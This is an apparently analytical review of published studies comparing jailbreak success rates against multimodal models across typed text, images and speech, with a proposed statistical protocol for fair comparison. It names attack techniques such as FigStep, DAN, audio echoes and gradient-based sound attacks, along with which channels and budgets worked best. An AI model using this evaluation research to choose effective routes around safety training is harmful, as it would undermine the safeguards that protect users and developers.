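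These weak results for spoken text led the team to design an attack on the sound. Using gradients from Qwen2-Audio, the attack succeeded on 90.0% of requests to that model within ten attempts. Spoken PAP had a similar success rate on the same model in JALMBench, 93.5% with 40 attempts and no gradients, though the two studies used different requests and judges. The comparison in *AudioJailbreak* includes only one spoken text attack, VoiceJailbreak, which is a weak baseline because it was by far the least successful of the wording attacks in the tests by Chen's team.

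The paper's rates are also hard to compare with those from other studies because they exclude requests that already succeed without an attack. On an open model called BLSP, the reported rate of 69.2% is consistent with nine successes out of only 13 remaining requests. A fair comparison would have to test a spoken text attack on the same 13 requests.

The sound attack did much worse without access to the target's weights. The team used each of eight open models as a surrogate to prepare recordings, then played them to GPT-4o's audio model, and none of the harmful requests succeeded. The claim in the paper's abstract that the attack can jailbreak GPT-4o refers to a separate test, in which a sound played after an innocent question made the model give a set rude reply. In JALMBench, spoken PAP, which needs no surrogate, succeeded on 82.9% of requests to a version of the same audio model. For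 an attacker who can only send recordings to a commercial model, the evidence clearly favors spoken text.

### Plain requests and developers' own tests

Developers usually want to know whether a model that refuses a typed request will also refuse the same words when spoken. The clearest published example is OpenAI's 2024 test of GPT-4o, which found a gap of two percentage points between typed and spoken requests. The test used the same model and the same words for both, so it isolates the effect of switching from text to speech well. It doesn't cover accents, emotion or background noise.

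External tests of GPT-4o's audio model found similarly small gaps, though they did not always run in the same direction. Peng and colleagues recorded success rates of 0.8% for typed requests and 3.3% for spoken ones, a difference of six requests out of 246. Chen and colleagues, testing a later version, found average scores of 0.06 for typed requests and 0.04 for spoken ones.

In JALMBench, models complied with an average of 21.5% of plain requests when spoken and 17.0% when typed. Almost all of that gap comes from LLaMA-Omni, which complied with 58.9% of spoken requests and 9.6% of typed ones. Without it, the averages are 18.1% for spoken requests and 17.7% for typed ones. Three other models had large gaps that roughly cancel out. VITA-1.0 complied much more often with spoken requests, while Spirit LM and SpeechGPT, the two older models that understood speech poorly, complied more often with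 typed ones. On the remaining eight models, the two rates were within about three points of each other.

In LLaMA-Omni's internal vectors, harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups when typed but a single group when spoken. The model may have done so badly because it had no basis for refusing harmful spoken requests while answering harmless ones. Qwen2-Audio uses a similar kind of encoder but kept the groups apart, and it complied with about 7% of requests whether they were typed or spoken.

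Peng and colleagues suggest that discrete audio tokens preserve safety training better than continuous encoders. Their main example is GLM-4-Voice, with attack success rates of 18.7% for text and 19.5% for speech. But elsewhere the paper gives the speech rate as 26.4%, which would make the gap nearly eight points. Qwen2-Audio's small gap shows that a continuous encoder can preserve safety training just as well.

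The typed half of the comparison also has a weakness. Six of the 12 models require some audio, so the team sent one second of silence with the typed text. One of the six, Freeze-Omni, accepts typed text only as part of its system prompt, where a model may treat it differently from a user's request. ICA succeeded on 98.4% of the spoken requests to Freeze-Omni and none of the typed ones. That gap may be due more to placing the text in the system prompt than to the use of speech.

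The choice of judge can also create a gap between text and speech. Chen's team also scored the same responses by checking for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". By that measure, plain requests succeeded 10% of the time when typed and 26% when spoken, which would make the models look far more vulnerable to speech. The StrongREJECT scores were 0.04 for typed requests and 0.05 for spoken ones. The models used refusal phrases less often when requests were spoken, but their responses were hardly more harmful.

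Synthetic speech seems a reasonable substitute for real voices in tests like these. When six volunteers recorded all the requests for Peng's team, the average success rate was 21.5%, compared with 22.1% for the default synthetic voice. Accents had little effect on average but a large one on some models. A British accent raised the rate on Spirit LM from 27% to 40% and lowered it on SALMONN from 39% to 19%. A developer who tests with one synthetic voice could miss differences this large.

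Newer voice products are harder to test in the same way. GPT-Live passes some requests to a separate model, so the typed and spoken versions of a request might reach different models. To measure the effect of speech alone, OpenAI would need to record which model responded and compare only the pairs in which the same model answered both versions.

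## Do images look weaker when the same requests are tested as text?

Speech is fairly easy to compare with text because a synthetic voice can read out the same words, but studies of images often change the words as well as the input type. Researchers disguise a harmful request, put the disguised version in a picture and compare it with the original request in typed text. If the picture succeeds more often, either the picture or the disguise could be responsible.

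Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text*, a workshop paper at the NeurIPS conference, report one of the widest gaps. They contrast a success rate of 0% for typed requests with more than 75% for altered images and recordings. The highest figure is 89%, for image attacks on Meta's Llama 4 models with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The gap was much smaller elsewhere. On a list of more general harmful requests, the same attack reached at most 40.8%. On GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V, a Chinese model, no image attack exceeded 24% even for the first group of requests. (The paper also claims more than 70% across all models for that group, which these figures contradict.)

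The text baseline was the original typed request. Some of these requests already had a framing, such as a story or a coding task, but none had the disguises used in the images. The FigStep attack rewords the request as a list before writing it in a picture. FigStep-Pro also splits the harmful words across several small pictures. A third attack removes the most harmful phrase from the typed request and puts only that phrase in a picture. Rewording a request, splitting its words and moving a phrase can all be done in typed text too, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test typed versions or a picture of the plain request.

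A full comparison needs both. Let T₀ be the success rate of the plain typed request, T₁ that of the disguised typed request and I₁ that of the disguised image. The published gap then has two parts:

I₁ − T₀ = (T₁ − T₀) + (I₁ − T₁)

The gap between a plain typed request and a disguised request in an image combines the effect of the disguise with the effect of the image. Testing the disguised request as text separates the two. Suppose the plain typed request succeeds 2% of the time and the disguised image 80%. If the disguised request succeeds 70% of the time when typed, the disguise accounts for 68 of the 78 points and the image for 10. If it succeeds only 10% of the time when typed, the disguise accounts for 8 points and the image for 70. The total gap is the same in both cases, but a developer would need better training against disguises in the first and better protection for images in the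 second.

Whether images look weaker than text depends on the model. When Tan and colleagues typed out the story from their comics, the text version was a stronger jailbreak than the comic on Gemma 3, but did about 20 points worse on Llama 3.2 Vision.

The audio half of *Beyond Text* comes closer to a full comparison because it includes plain speech. With the first group of requests, GPT-4o's audio model complied with 25% of plain spoken requests and 74% of those with an added echo, so the echo accounts for 49 of the 74 points. The other 25 points are an uncertain measure of the effect of switching from text to speech, because the 0% for typed text came from a different version of GPT-4o. The Gemini models in the audio test had no typed baseline.

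The selection of prompts also favored images. For their general list, Kumar and colleagues sampled attacks from earlier benchmarks but left out those that didn't show text in a picture, because those attacks had worked poorly on the models under test. The image success rate is therefore an estimate for the more successful kinds of image attack.

### Separating the image from the jailbreak

Derner and Batistič (2025) varied the channel and the jailbreak separately in *Beyond Words*, a paper from a workshop on language model security. They sent each harmful request as typed text and as a picture of the same words in plain black letters on a white background. They tested both versions with and without a typed jailbreak in the system prompt, using a version of the role-play prompt DAN.

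They tested three models in June 2025, using three samples of 140 requests in seven languages (English, German, French, Spanish, Czech, Slovenian and Valencian). The table gives the average percentage of responses that GPT-4o judged harmful. The averages for the seven languages are calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

| Model and language | Typed | Typed, with jailbreak | Image | Image, with jailbreak |
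|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, English | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, seven languages | 1.3 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 11.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout, English | 11 | 21 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama 4 Scout, seven languages | 4.9 | 12.1 | 9.7 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, English | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, seven languages | 3.4 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 13.3 |

On GPT-4.1 mini, moving the plain request from typed text into an image raised the success rate by about 15 points across the seven languages. Adding the DAN jailbreak raised the rate by less than one point with typed text and lowered it by about 5 points with the image. The model also refused more often with the jailbreak than without it, in every language and for both typed text and images, so OpenAI had probably trained it to recognize DAN.

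Llama 4 Scout was more vulnerable to the jailbreak than to the switch from text to images. Across the seven languages, the jailbreak raised the success rate by about 7 points for typed requests and 6 for images, while moving the request into a picture raised it by 4 or 5. In English, however, using a picture lowered the success rate by 7 points, with or without the jailbreak.

This result makes the 89% in *Beyond Text* harder to attribute to images, because that paper also tested Llama 4 Scout. It reports FigStep-Pro success rates of 85% to 89% on Scout and the other Llama 4 model for its first group of requests. If pictures by themselves bypassed Scout's safety training, a plain English request should have succeeded more often as a picture than as text, but it succeeded less often. This isn't proof, because the two studies used different requests and the disguise may work only in combination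 with a picture. But anyone who attributes the gap to the image alone now needs to provide evidence for that.

Derner and Batistič conclude that images raise success rates above those of ordinary text jailbreaks. This holds for GPT-4.1 mini in all seven languages, but on Llama 4 Scout the text jailbreak, DAN, did better than the plain image in four of them, including English (21% against 4%). DAN is also a weak choice to represent text jailbreaks, because it had little effect on GPT-4.1 mini.

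The image results varied widely by language. On GPT-4.1 mini, the success rate for pictures ranged from 5% in English to 32% in Valencian, while the rate for typed text stayed at 1% or 2% in all seven languages. On Qwen2-VL, pictures made almost no difference in English or Spanish but raised the success rate by 20 percentage points in both Czech and Slovenian. The translations were automatic and may contain errors, but the pictures and typed text used the same words, so poor translation alone can't explain the gap.

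The jailbreak was always typed, even when the request was a picture, so the study doesn't show what happens when the jailbreak is part of the image. The fourth column shows results for a combined text and image attack by someone who can set the system prompt.

### The same scenarios with and without a picture

Ford and colleagues at the data company Appen ran the largest matched comparison, testing 363 scenarios with and without an image. Both versions of a scenario used the same strategy, such as role-play or persuasion, so the text-only request was disguised in a comparable way. The team sent both versions to four models in English and Mexican Spanish. Nine people per language rated every response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), for a total of 52,272 ratings.

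The scenarios came from *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025), an earlier English-language study that tested the previous generation of models with 17 raters. The table combines the two studies. The percentages are shares of individual ratings above 1, so a response that three of nine people found harmful counts as a third of a success.

| Model | English, text | English, with image | Spanish, text | Spanish, with image |
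|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.1 | 8.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 | 7.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pixtral 12B | 63.6 | 61.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.9 | 45.4 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 17.7 | 18.6 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4 | 45.5 | 33.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 34.8 |

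Among the older models, text was far more successful than images on GPT-4o and twice as successful on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while images did better on Qwen VL Plus. These results count a rating of 2 as a success, which is a loose definition because a 2 means only minor harm, but a stricter one doesn't change the order. If only ratings of 3 or more counted, the success rates would be 24% for text and 6% with an image on GPT-4o, and 26% and 36% on Qwen VL Plus.

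Most of these gaps disappeared in the next generation. The 22-point gap on GPT-4o became a one-point gap in the other direction on GPT-5. The exception was Mistral's Pixtral Large, on which English text did about 10 points better than images. The Qwen results are harder to interpret as a trend because Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni belong to different product lines.

Ford and colleagues found a credible difference between text and images for all four models in Spanish, but only for Pixtral Large in English. The Spanish differences are all below 3 points, and the analysis probably makes them look more certain than they are. Each model gave only one response to each version of a scenario, and nine people rated that response. The statistical model adjusts for the scenario and the rater, but not for how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary. If each scenario counts only once, chance could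 easily produce a gap of about 5 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or 7 on Pixtral Large. Among the newer models, only the 10-point gap on Pixtral Large in English is larger than that.

The paper's main conclusion is that verbal tricks work less well in Spanish while visual attacks work better, which would mean that the two exploit separate weaknesses. Its evidence for the visual half is that scenarios built around a harmful picture succeeded more often in Spanish. As the paper describes the analysis, though, that estimate covers the text-only versions of those scenarios as well as the versions with images. The overall success rates for images don't show a general increase either. In Spanish, they fell on GPT-5 and Pixtral Large, barely changed on Claude and rose by 3 points on Qwen Omni, where the rate for text rose by 6. The comparison between text and images is also more reliable than the one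 between languages, because the same people rated text and images within each language, but different people rated the two languages.

The near-equal rates, averaged over all 363 scenarios, mostly measure the effect of adding a picture to a typed attack. In 211 of the scenarios, the image version paired harmful typed text with a harmless picture. The harmful words were typed in both versions, so a refusal learned on text could work equally well in both. Only 89 scenarios put text inside the picture, as Derner and Batistič did, and the other 63 used a harmful picture with a harmless or ambiguous caption.

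The two versions of the prompts may also have received unequal effort. In the original study, the writers could revise a prompt and send it again if a model refused, but Ford and colleagues don't report how many revisions each version received. If the writers worked harder on one version, the older results would partly reflect that extra effort. The newer models received the finished prompts without further revision, so the low success rates against them show how well existing prompts carried over, not what a persistent attacker could achieve.

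### Benchmarks with separate text and image tests

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tests text and images under one framework but doesn't match the text tests to the image tests. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of the consortium's jailbreak benchmark. Its main measure, the resilience gap, is the share of safe responses to ordinary harmful prompts minus the share when the same prompts carry a jailbreak. A model that responds safely 90% of the time without jailbreaks and 65% of the time with them has a resilience gap of 25 points.

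MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports an average gap of 19.81 points for text and 25.27 points for text with images. The two tests also differed in almost everything else, so the larger gap doesn't show that images are weaker. The text test covered 39 models and used 1,200 prompts in 12 categories of harm, while the image test covered five models and used 400 prompts in five categories. Many of the image prompts ask whether to do something dangerous shown in a picture, and the model fails if it encourages the user, which is a different kind of failure from giving instructions for a crime.

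The judge's errors alone could account for the difference. On text, it missed 17.1% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. On images, it missed 5.5% and wrongly flagged 9.0%. Under the earlier formula for judge errors, a measured change equals the true change multiplied by TPR − FPR. That multiplier is 0.829 − 0.297 = 0.532 for text and 0.945 − 0.090 = 0.855 for images, so judge errors shrink any real change on text by nearly half. Dividing the measured gaps by these multipliers gives corrected gaps of about 37 points for text and 30 for images, which reverses their order.

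This correction is rough because the error rates for images come from prompts without a jailbreak, and the judge may do worse on responses to attacks. But it shows that a 5-point difference between these two tests is no evidence of a weaker channel. Goel and colleagues treat the two as independent benchmarks and grade them separately. They also withhold the names of the models, so readers can't match a model's results across the two tests.

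MLCommons planned a full version of the jailbreak benchmark for early 2026 but still describes it as a version 0.5 draft. It plans to bring the image test up to the level of the text test.

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, standardize more of how image attacks are tested. They test 13 image attacks on a set of requests covering 50 types of risk, with the same judge and the same rule for success. The judge scores how harmful a response is, how well it fulfills the request and how detailed it is. All three scores must reach a minimum, so a harmful but vague answer doesn't count. This makes the image attacks easier to compare than if their results came from separate papers.

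The benchmark has no text-only condition, so it can't compare images with text. FigStep succeeded on 4.2% of requests to GPT-5, 15.8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 51.3% to GLM-4.1V, an open model. These figures suggest that GPT-5 was well protected against FigStep, but without typed versions of the same disguised requests, they don't show whether it was more or less vulnerable to images than to text.

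The attacks also require different resources. Five of them use gradients, and the benchmark reports their results on MiniGPT-4, the early open model that Qi and colleagues attacked. The other eight need only ordinary access, and they were run on newer models, so the two groups can't be ranked against each other. Among those eight, some prepare a picture in advance, while others, such as HIMRD, revise their queries based on the model's responses.

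An image attack can also fail because the model can't follow a complicated image. MML, an attack that encodes the request and asks the model to decode it, succeeded on 56.6% of requests to GPT-4o but only 0.3% to DeepSeek-VL2. Yet DeepSeek-VL2 was much more vulnerable than GPT-4o to the simpler FigStep (44.5% against 9.7%). DeepSeek-VL2's responses to MML scored 1.19 out of 5 for fulfilling the request, lower than the scores of models that usually refused, so it probably failed to decode the requests.

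### What might explain the differences

In the matched tests, using images raised success rates on GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen VL Plus but lowered them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, in English, Pixtral Large. Images made no clear difference on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Qwen Omni, and the result on Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2-VL depended on the language. None of these models dates from 2026. The results also depend on the attack, since images had the lowest success rates on all six older models in the Best-of-N tests.

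The results for GPT-4.1 mini fit the usual explanation for weaker refusals on image inputs, that most refusal training used typed text. The model rarely complied with typed requests in any of the seven languages, so its refusals carried over across languages. They carried over less well to pictures, especially in languages less common in training data. In Slovenian, the refusal rate fell from 79% for typed text to 54% for pictures, and the jailbreak success rate rose from 2% to 21%.

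Changing a model's training gives more direct evidence. Jia and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, before and after extra safety training on examples with images. The success rate of the FigStep attack fell from 15.5% to zero, and that of the HIMRD attack fell from about 20% to 1.2%. The model's weakness to these attacks therefore depended on its training and was not a fixed property of image input. However, the extra training may have lowered these rates by making the model refuse more requests about images, including harmless ones, which the rates don't measure.

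The same explanation can't account for models on which typed requests succeed more often. In English, Llama 4 Scout refused 84% of requests shown as pictures and 74% of typed ones. Pictures therefore succeeded less often at least partly because the model refused more of them, not just because it had trouble reading the words. Meta may have trained the model to be more cautious with images, or text in a picture may resemble known attacks such as FigStep. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't see the training data or any filters around the model when they test it through an API.

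The rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be nearly equal because OpenAI and Anthropic extended their safety training to images, which the LLaVA experiment suggests is possible, or because most of the scenarios left the harmful words in typed text. Ford and colleagues have published their ratings, so other researchers could check this by comparing text and images on only the 89 scenarios that moved the text into the picture.

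## How would a fair comparison be run from start to finish?

The main published comparisons of text, images and audio all leave something unequal, but a team could run a much fairer one with existing tools. It should start by writing down the claim it wants to test, because each reading of "weaker" needs a different experiment. Developers mostly need the practical reading, which is how far a competent attacker gets for the same effort. One testable version is that an attacker allowed up to 100 calls to the target model per request succeeds on more requests through speech than through typed text. Settling on the claim before seeing any results prevents the team from switching later to whichever reading gives the most striking answer.

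### One attacker, one model, one list of requests

Suppose the attacker is an ordinary customer who sends text, pictures and recordings to an omni-model through its API. This attacker doesn't need to hide the attack from anyone, so the comparison needs no limit on how noticeable the changes to the inputs are. All three channels should reach the same version of the model through the same service, with the same filters, system prompt and temperature. Few closed models allow this. The only closed models in *Omni-SafetyBench* are Google's Gemini models, because their APIs accept text, pictures and sound together. An open model such as Qwen3-Omni is easier for other teams to retest because its weights stay the same.

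Image and audio attacks can also include typed text. For example, Hughes and colleagues sent every picture with a typed sentence telling the model to follow the instructions in the picture. A fair comparison should either ban typed text alongside pictures and recordings or use the same neutral sentence every time.

The team also has to check that each request stayed the same when it was converted to a picture or recording. For *Omni-SafetyBench*, software read the words back from the pictures and transcribed the recordings of 972 requests. At first, 97.8% of the pictures and 98.4% of the recordings matched the original wording exactly, and the researchers corrected the rest. With background noise, only 95.2% of the recordings matched, so about one in 20 might have expressed a different request.

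### Does the model understand every channel equally well?

A model can look safe only because it misunderstood a request, which *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) calls "safety-by-failure". The vision model PALO gave unsafe responses at most 4% of the time when harmful requests were written in Bengali, Hindi or Urdu inside images, probably because it couldn't read the text.

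Differences in comprehension are common even in strong models. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the same multiple-choice questions with text, pictures and sound in different roles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, did substantially worse when audio replaced text. One of the benchmark's tasks would suit a jailbreak study well. The model must identify the exact words in a picture or recording, and the wrong options differ from the correct one by only one or two words.

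The check has to be as hard as the attack. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's average gap between typed and spoken versions was 3.1% on fairly easy questions but 19.7% on questions that needed more reasoning. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) also reports that the gap depends heavily on the task. A model may therefore follow a plain spoken question but lose track of a jailbreak that wraps a request in a story or code.

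The team can write a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, with similar length and structure, and put it through the same conversions and disguises. It then sorts the responses into correct answers, misunderstandings and refusals. The refusals matter because a model that refuses almost all requests in one channel, harmless ones included, will look robust there. When Tan and colleagues sent 100 harmless requests in several formats, plain text and text laid over pictures drew the most refusals.

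A small test can't establish that the model understands requests equally well across input types. Suppose it answers 95% of 159 harmless requests correctly when typed and 93% when spoken, and answers only one version correctly for 6% of them. The 95% confidence interval for typed accuracy minus spoken accuracy runs from about −2 to 6 points, so spoken accuracy could still be six points lower. With 500 requests, the interval narrows to between about 0 and 4 points.

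If the model understands one channel less well than the others, the comparison can still go ahead. The team should report one result for all requests together and another for only those whose harmless twins the model understood in all three channels.

### The minimum set of attacks

Each channel needs at least four tests, and each one rules out a different explanation for a high or low success rate.

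| Test in each channel | Target calls per request | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, typed, drawn as lettering or read aloud | 1 | The model would have complied without any attack |
| The same plain request, repeated | Up to 100 | The attack succeeds only because it gets many tries |
| The strongest text attack, typed, drawn or read aloud | Up to 100 | The wording does the work, whatever the channel |
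| An attack designed for the channel | Up to 100 | The channel looks safe because nobody tried to exploit it |

Repeating the plain request can be a strong baseline. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, it succeeded 42% of the time according to an informal manual review, so a 45% success rate for an image attack under the same conditions would have been almost no evidence that the image helped.

The text attack should also be tuned on the same input type it is tested on. If it revises its wording after each refusal, the revisions in the audio test should be based on the model's responses to the spoken version, not the typed one.

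Tuning the attacks equally is harder to arrange. One workable rule is to try 20 settings of each channel's attack on 50 practice requests, with ten calls per request, which takes 10,000 calls to the target model per channel. The team then locks the best setting for each channel and runs it on new requests. This stops the team from tuning only its favorite attack and running the others with default settings, though it doesn't make up for the extra years of research on text attacks.

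Copying a baseline from an earlier paper would undo much of this work. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published text attacks and tested them under conditions that matched the original papers as closely as possible. The new success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, ranging from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. Some of the difference may reflect errors in the rebuilt code. Fang and colleagues gave a second round of repairs only to attacks that fell more than ten points short, which makes the match look somewhat better. Still, 5.7 points is as large as many of the reported gaps between channels.

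### Success against calls, tokens and dollars

The main graph should show the success rate in each channel at every budget from one to 100 calls. Two more should plot it against tokens processed and dollars spent. The team should say how it arranged the calls, since 100 calls could mean one response to each of 100 versions of a request or ten responses to each of ten versions. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

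A fair comparison lists dollar costs separately for the target, the attacker's model and the judge. Hughes and colleagues published costs only for text, and their totals include the GPT-4o judge. On cheap models such as GPT-4o mini, the judge accounted for 95% of the total, so the totals for those models mostly measure the price of judging. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the judge's computation as part of the attack, while He and colleagues leave it out of their call counts. Separate figures let readers include the judge or leave it out.

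The team should then state whether the ranking changes between the graphs. Suppose speech breaks 55% of requests within 100 calls and text breaks 50%, but text would reach 62% with 1,000 calls. At the earlier hypothetical prices of $0.011 per spoken call and $0.0011 per typed call, $1.10 buys either 100 spoken calls or 1,000 typed ones. An attacker limited to 100 calls would therefore do better with speech, but one limited to $1.10 would do better with text.

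A ranking that holds on all three graphs is more useful than a single success rate because it doesn't depend on which resource limits the attacker. A developer rarely knows whether future attackers will run out of calls or money first. Sometimes the ranking on one graph determines the ranking on the others. If text leads at every number of calls, and each text call also uses fewer tokens and less money, then text must lead on tokens and dollars too, because the same budget covers at least as many text calls and extra calls never lower the share of requests broken. A lead can disappear when the scale changes only if the leading channel uses more tokens or money per call.

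### How certain is an eight-point gap?

*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) found statistical tests in only about 5% of the jailbreak papers it surveyed. Yet the uncertainty from a typical list of requests is large. For a success rate p measured on n requests, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 159 requests and a success rate of 56%, the formula gives a margin of error of 7.7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 64%. The formula is unreliable near 0% or 100%. One success in 159 would give a range from −0.6% to 1.9%, although a success rate can't be negative. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for this reason, which would give a range from 0.1% to 3.5% for the same result.

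A comparison between two channels can be more precise than their separate margins of error would imply, because both are tested on the same requests. Some requests are hard in every channel. Hughes and colleagues found moderate correlations between the number of attempts a request took in text, images and audio. A paired test removes the effect of this shared difficulty by using only the requests where the jailbreak succeeds in one channel and fails in the other.

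Suppose text breaks 60 of 100 requests, speech breaks 52, and both break the same 45. Text alone then breaks 15, speech alone breaks 7, and 33 resist both. If the channels were equally weak, each of the 22 disagreements would be like a coin flip. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7, in either direction, is

2 × [C(22,0) + C(22,1) + … + C(22,7)] / 2²² ≈ 0.13,

where C(22,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 22 disagreements. This calculation is known as the exact McNemar test. A result of 0.13 is well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test has not established the eight-point gap. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 17 points. If the team had ignored the pairing, the interval would have been wider still, from −6 to 22.

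The team would need about 270 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, assuming the same rate of disagreement. Without pairing, it would need about 600 in each channel. Comparing all three pairs of channels requires a stricter threshold, which raises the paired figure to around 360. The final test would then cost at most $1,500 for target calls at the hypothetical prices, mostly for audio. With only 159 requests, a paired test could reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more.

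In the Best-of-N results, text's 31-point lead over images on GPT-4o is far larger than chance could explain, but its four-point lead on Claude 3 Opus is smaller than the unpaired margin of about seven points. Speech leads text by 10 and 11 points on the two Gemini models, and these leads are about as large as their margins. Pairing would probably narrow the margins, but it requires the result for each request in each channel.

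### Repeated runs and lucky winners

Choosing different requests would change the result, and so would running the same attack again. When Hughes et al. replayed inputs that had already worked, they got harmful responses only 30% of the time with text, 25% with images and 15% with audio. The error bars on their main graphs come from reshuffling the attempts on the same 159 requests, so they reflect chance in the order of attempts but not in the choice of requests. A study by He et al. resampled whole requests instead, which is more useful for generalizing to new requests.

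Running the full attack several times in each channel reduces the first kind of luck. If an attack on a request succeeds in half of all runs, the request scores either 0 or 1 after a single run, but near 0.5 after five. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing the questions and averaging over repeated runs can reveal differences several times smaller than could be detected otherwise. But five runs on each of 100 requests still cover only 100 requests, and treating them as 500 would make the result look far too certain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating errors by group when questions are related, and the same method works for one request recorded in several voices.

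The judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes running it several times and counting a success only if every verdict agrees. With three verdicts, a borderline response that the judge accepts half the time would pass only 12.5% of the time. The rule also excludes some real successes, since one that the judge accepts 90% of the time would pass only 73% of the time. It can't fix a mistake the judge makes every time, so the team still needs human labels from each channel.

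Reporting only the best of many attacks creates a bias that more runs won't remove. Suppose a team tries ten text attacks on 100 requests, and each has a true success rate of 50%. If their errors are independent, the best one will score about 58% on average by luck. A single audio attack with the same true rate will average 50%. Retesting the winning text attack on new requests would remove the false lead.

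Selection matters even more when the versions really differ. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 36 versions of one text attack on Mistral-7B. The best version succeeded on 81% of requests, about five times the average, and for every request at least one version succeeded. All three figures could be useful, but they measure different things. If a study uses the 100% figure for text, it should count the calls made by all 36 versions and allow the image and audio attacks the same number.

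### What three published comparisons held equal

The table applies the main parts of this protocol to three studies that sent the same requests through more than one channel.

| Condition | Hughes and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | *Omni-SafetyBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same requests | Yes, 159 | Yes, 100 | Yes, 972 |
| Same model and service | Not for GPT-4o audio | Yes | Yes |
| Equal target calls | Yes, if compared at 7,200 | No, from 1 to 25 attempts | Yes, but no search for jailbreaks |
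| Tokens or dollars | Dollars, for text only | Not reported | Not reported |
| Model's comprehension tested | No | No | Yes, with harmless questions |
| Plain request tested | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain request repeated | Yes, 500 times | No | No |
| Text attack converted to the other channels | Only prefixes, on Gemini | Yes, three attacks | No |
| Equal tuning | No | No | Not applicable |
| Human check of the judge | All flagged responses | Not reported | 500 responses |
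| Paired test | No | No | No |

Hughes and colleagues best controlled the number of calls, Chen and colleagues had the most relevant baseline, and *Omni-SafetyBench* is the only study with a proper comprehension check. But its main results can't be used to rank text, images and audio, because they average the three into a single figure for each model.

The missing paired tests would take the least work to add, because the researchers already have a result for every request in every channel and wouldn't need to call a model again. Chen and colleagues would need a paired test that handles scores between 0 and 1, such as one on the difference between each request's typed and spoken scores. They would have learned little from repeating plain requests, because they set the temperature to zero.

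### Guidance from standards bodies

No standards body appears to have published a procedure for comparing jailbreaks across text, image and audio inputs. The closest documents cover ordinary benchmarks. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft guide, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft focuses on what models can do, but *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response from Princeton, points out that the draft's introduction mentions that many of the practices also apply to robustness.

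A companion report from NIST is more useful for the statistics. It uses generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation in the results. NIST tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks, but none of the benchmarks tested jailbreaks. Once a team has several runs of each request in all three channels, it could adapt the method to estimate the effects of channel, request and run together.

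Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes red-team testing, the deliberate search for weaknesses that includes jailbreaking. The most directly relevant advice therefore comes from researchers such as Chouldechova and colleagues. In addition to setting two conditions for comparing success rates, they recommend that studies report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack method.
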